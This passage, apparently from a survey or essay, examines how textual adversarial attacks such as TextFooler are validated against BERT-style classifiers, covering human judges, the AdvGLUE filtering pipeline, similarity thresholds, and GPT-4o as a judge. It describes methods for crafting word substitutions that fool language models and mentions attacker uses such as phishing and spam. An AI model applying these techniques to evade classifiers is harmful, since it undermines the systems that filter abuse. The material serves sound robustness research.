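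In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked judges whether TextFooler's changes preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average was 3.28, below the 4 that they propose as a minimum. This doesn't necessarily contradict the good result for TextFooler, because a sentence can lose some of its meaning without changing from positive to negative. For example, TextFooler changed "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick", which still isn't praise. In a worse case, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

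Judges' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Jin and colleagues asked two judges per task whether TextFooler's sentences were similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because the sentences share most of their words, even if their meanings differ.

Results also vary with the task and the length of the text. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), judges classified 94% of altered IMDB reviews correctly, although the replacements came from the same pool that PWWS uses. Length may partly explain this, because Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, and a long review gives readers much more evidence of the writer's opinion. But the judges also scored 91% on MNLI, whose sentence pairs are mostly far shorter than reviews, so length can't be the whole explanation. In *A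 Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers assigned the original topic to only 77% of altered AG News items, although the attack had changed just 6.2% of the words.

Tasks that depend on exact wording are especially sensitive to word substitutions. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people classified 71.5% of TextFooler's sentences correctly when deciding whether two questions were equivalent. Many of the errors came from poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

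Researchers have also begun to use language models as judges. *LBA* (2026) reports a consistency score from GPT-4o, apparently the share of altered texts to which it still gives the original label. For four earlier attacks on MR, the scores ranged from 60.61% to 66.11%, compared with 91.5% accuracy on the original texts. These scores are hard to interpret because altered sentences can fool GPT-4o too, as the attacks on language models showed. If GPT-4o keeps the original label, the sentence is probably valid. If it changes the label, the meaning may have changed, or the alteration may have fooled GPT-4o as it fooled the surrogates. Rejecting every sentence whose label changes would therefore discard some of the best adversarial sentences.

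### AdvGLUE: votes followed by human checks

The closest published test of a vote followed by human review is AdvGLUE, a benchmark by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*. It tests models on altered versions of five language tasks, including sentiment classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For most of the automatic attacks, the selection worked as follows:

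1. Attack BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. Keep only sentences that fool all three.
3. Reject word-level changes that affect more than 15% of the words. For sentence-level changes, keep those most similar to the original.
4. Show each remaining sentence to five trained annotators.
5. Keep it if at least four agree on a label and that label is the original one.

This filter requires a unanimous vote, so it is stricter than the majority filter. Two of the three surrogates were also based on RoBERTa, so their votes probably overlapped.

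In the paper's detailed account, automatic checks removed about 60% to 80% of the sentences because they didn't transfer or had too many changed words. Annotators disagreed on about 30% to 40% of the remainder and agreed on a different label for another 20% to 30%. So people rejected roughly half or more of the sentences that had fooled every surrogate and met the limits on change. The abstract instead attributes the whole rejection rate of around 90% to changed meaning or confused annotators.

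The attacks didn't cause all of those rejections. If each annotator independently gave the expected label 88.8% of the time, like the readers of unaltered reviews in the 2023 study, the four-of-five rule would reject about 10% of unaltered sentences, which leaves most of the rejections unexplained. AdvGLUE doesn't show that the surrogate vote caused the rest, because the annotators didn't check a comparison group of sentences that had failed to transfer. Such a comparison would test the three-group example directly.

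The human checks reduced the success rates. On sentiment classification, TextFooler fooled the surrogates on 95.38% of the texts they had classified correctly, but the rate fell to 8.97% after all the checks.

AdvGLUE also provides some of the best evidence that valid surviving sentences fool models that were not among the surrogates. The next table shows how four such models performed, averaged over the five tasks, on the TextFooler sentences that passed every check.

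| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ALBERT | 66.71% |
| DeBERTa | 65.07% |
| T5 | 60.04% |
| ELECTRA | 43.07% |

These models averaged between 90% and 94% on the ordinary versions of the tasks. People had agreed on the original labels, so changed meaning can't account for most of the fall. But the table doesn't separate the effect of the vote from that of the attack, because Wang and colleagues give no comparable figures for valid sentences that failed the vote.

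### What similarity scores and word limits can't guarantee

Most attacks use an automatic score instead of human judges. A program turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and computes the cosine similarity

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The score is only as good as the program that makes the vectors. Morris and colleagues report that the sentence encoder in TextFooler had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity. That is good for ranking sentence pairs, but it leaves plenty of room for individual mistakes.

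Similarity scores can stay high even when a replacement reverses a sentence's meaning, as a crude encoder shows. Suppose the encoder adds up one vector per word, and the vectors of different words have length one and are at right angles. If an attacker replaces one word in an n-word sentence with no repeated words, the similarity is (n − 1)/n. In a 20-word review it is 0.95 whether "good" becomes "decent" or "bad". In a 200-word review it is 0.995, so a fixed threshold would allow more replacements in longer texts. Real encoders distinguish words much better, but the score can still stay high because most of the sentence is unchanged.

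Similarity scores for single words have a related problem, because antonyms appear in similar contexts and can end up with similar vectors. TextFooler uses word vectors adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart. This helps separate "good" from "bad", but it doesn't help when the substitute is a synonym for a different sense of the word than the one used in the sentence.

Morris and colleagues tested how much stricter the thresholds needed to be before judges accepted the results. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker.

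| Dataset | Meaning rating, original TextFooler | Meaning rating, strict version | Success rate, original TextFooler | Success rate, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Similarity scores can improve the average sentence if people help set the thresholds, but far fewer attacks then succeed. The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% when the sentence threshold was removed and 11.6% when the grammar checker was removed. Strict thresholds also reject many harmless changes, so some of the lost successes were valid.

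A limit on changed words guarantees even less about the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether readers gave a sentence its original label, although readers considered sentences with fewer changes clearer and less suspicious. Replacing one word is enough to change the label if that word expresses the opinion. Overlap measures, such as the METEOR scores Haroon and colleagues used in work on disguising authorship, have the same limitation when most words stay in place.

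Grammar checkers cannot replace readers either. One checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts in the 2023 study, while participants who saw the originals alongside them reported new errors in 40.6%.

### When invalid sentences still matter

Benchmark builders can add human review after the filter, as AdvGLUE did. The vote then reduces the number of sentences people have to read. In the three-group example, a reviewer who reads all 1,000 unfiltered candidates finds 155 that keep their meaning and fool the target, or one for every 6.5 sentences. Reading only the 151 survivors of the two-of-three filter yields 57, or one for every 2.6. The filter loses almost two-thirds of the useful sentences but cuts the reading by about 85%.

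Human review works best if people do the task themselves instead of rating similarity. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), which tests reading comprehension, two annotators answered a question from the altered passage, and a third answered when only one of them was right. An attacker with a single message to send can also read the surviving sentences and choose a sensible one. The claim that voting helps to find good adversarial sentences therefore holds if people review the results, but a published success rate that includes unreviewed sentences is still unreliable.

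Another reply is that a sentence may do harm even if people find it odd or misread it. Whether it does depends on what the attacker needs the text to do. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news, hate speech and phishing emails have to work on human readers, so an altered version that no longer conveys the message is useless. They make an exception for systems that don't involve people. Morris and colleagues add the case of someone distributing illegal copies of documents to recipients who know the text has been altered and don't care, as long as they can still understand it. A spammer may likewise tolerate clumsy sentences around a working link.

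This reply supports claims about unnatural sentences that still serve the attacker's purpose, but it is much weaker for sentences whose meaning has changed. If software alone decides on a loan, writing "short credit history" might help an applicant whose history is poor, but so might writing "excellent credit history". In the second case the applicant is lying, and the classifier is responding correctly to a false statement. That is a real problem for the lender, but it doesn't show whether a harmless change of wording can fool the classifier.

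Invalid sentences can also harm a defender who uses them for adversarial training, because they keep their original labels, which are now wrong. In the three-group example, about a third of the sentences that survive the two-of-three filter would carry a wrong label. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler sentences to one classifier's training data and 825 sentences from their strict version to another's. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly with the TextFooler sentences and rose slightly with the strict ones. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack.
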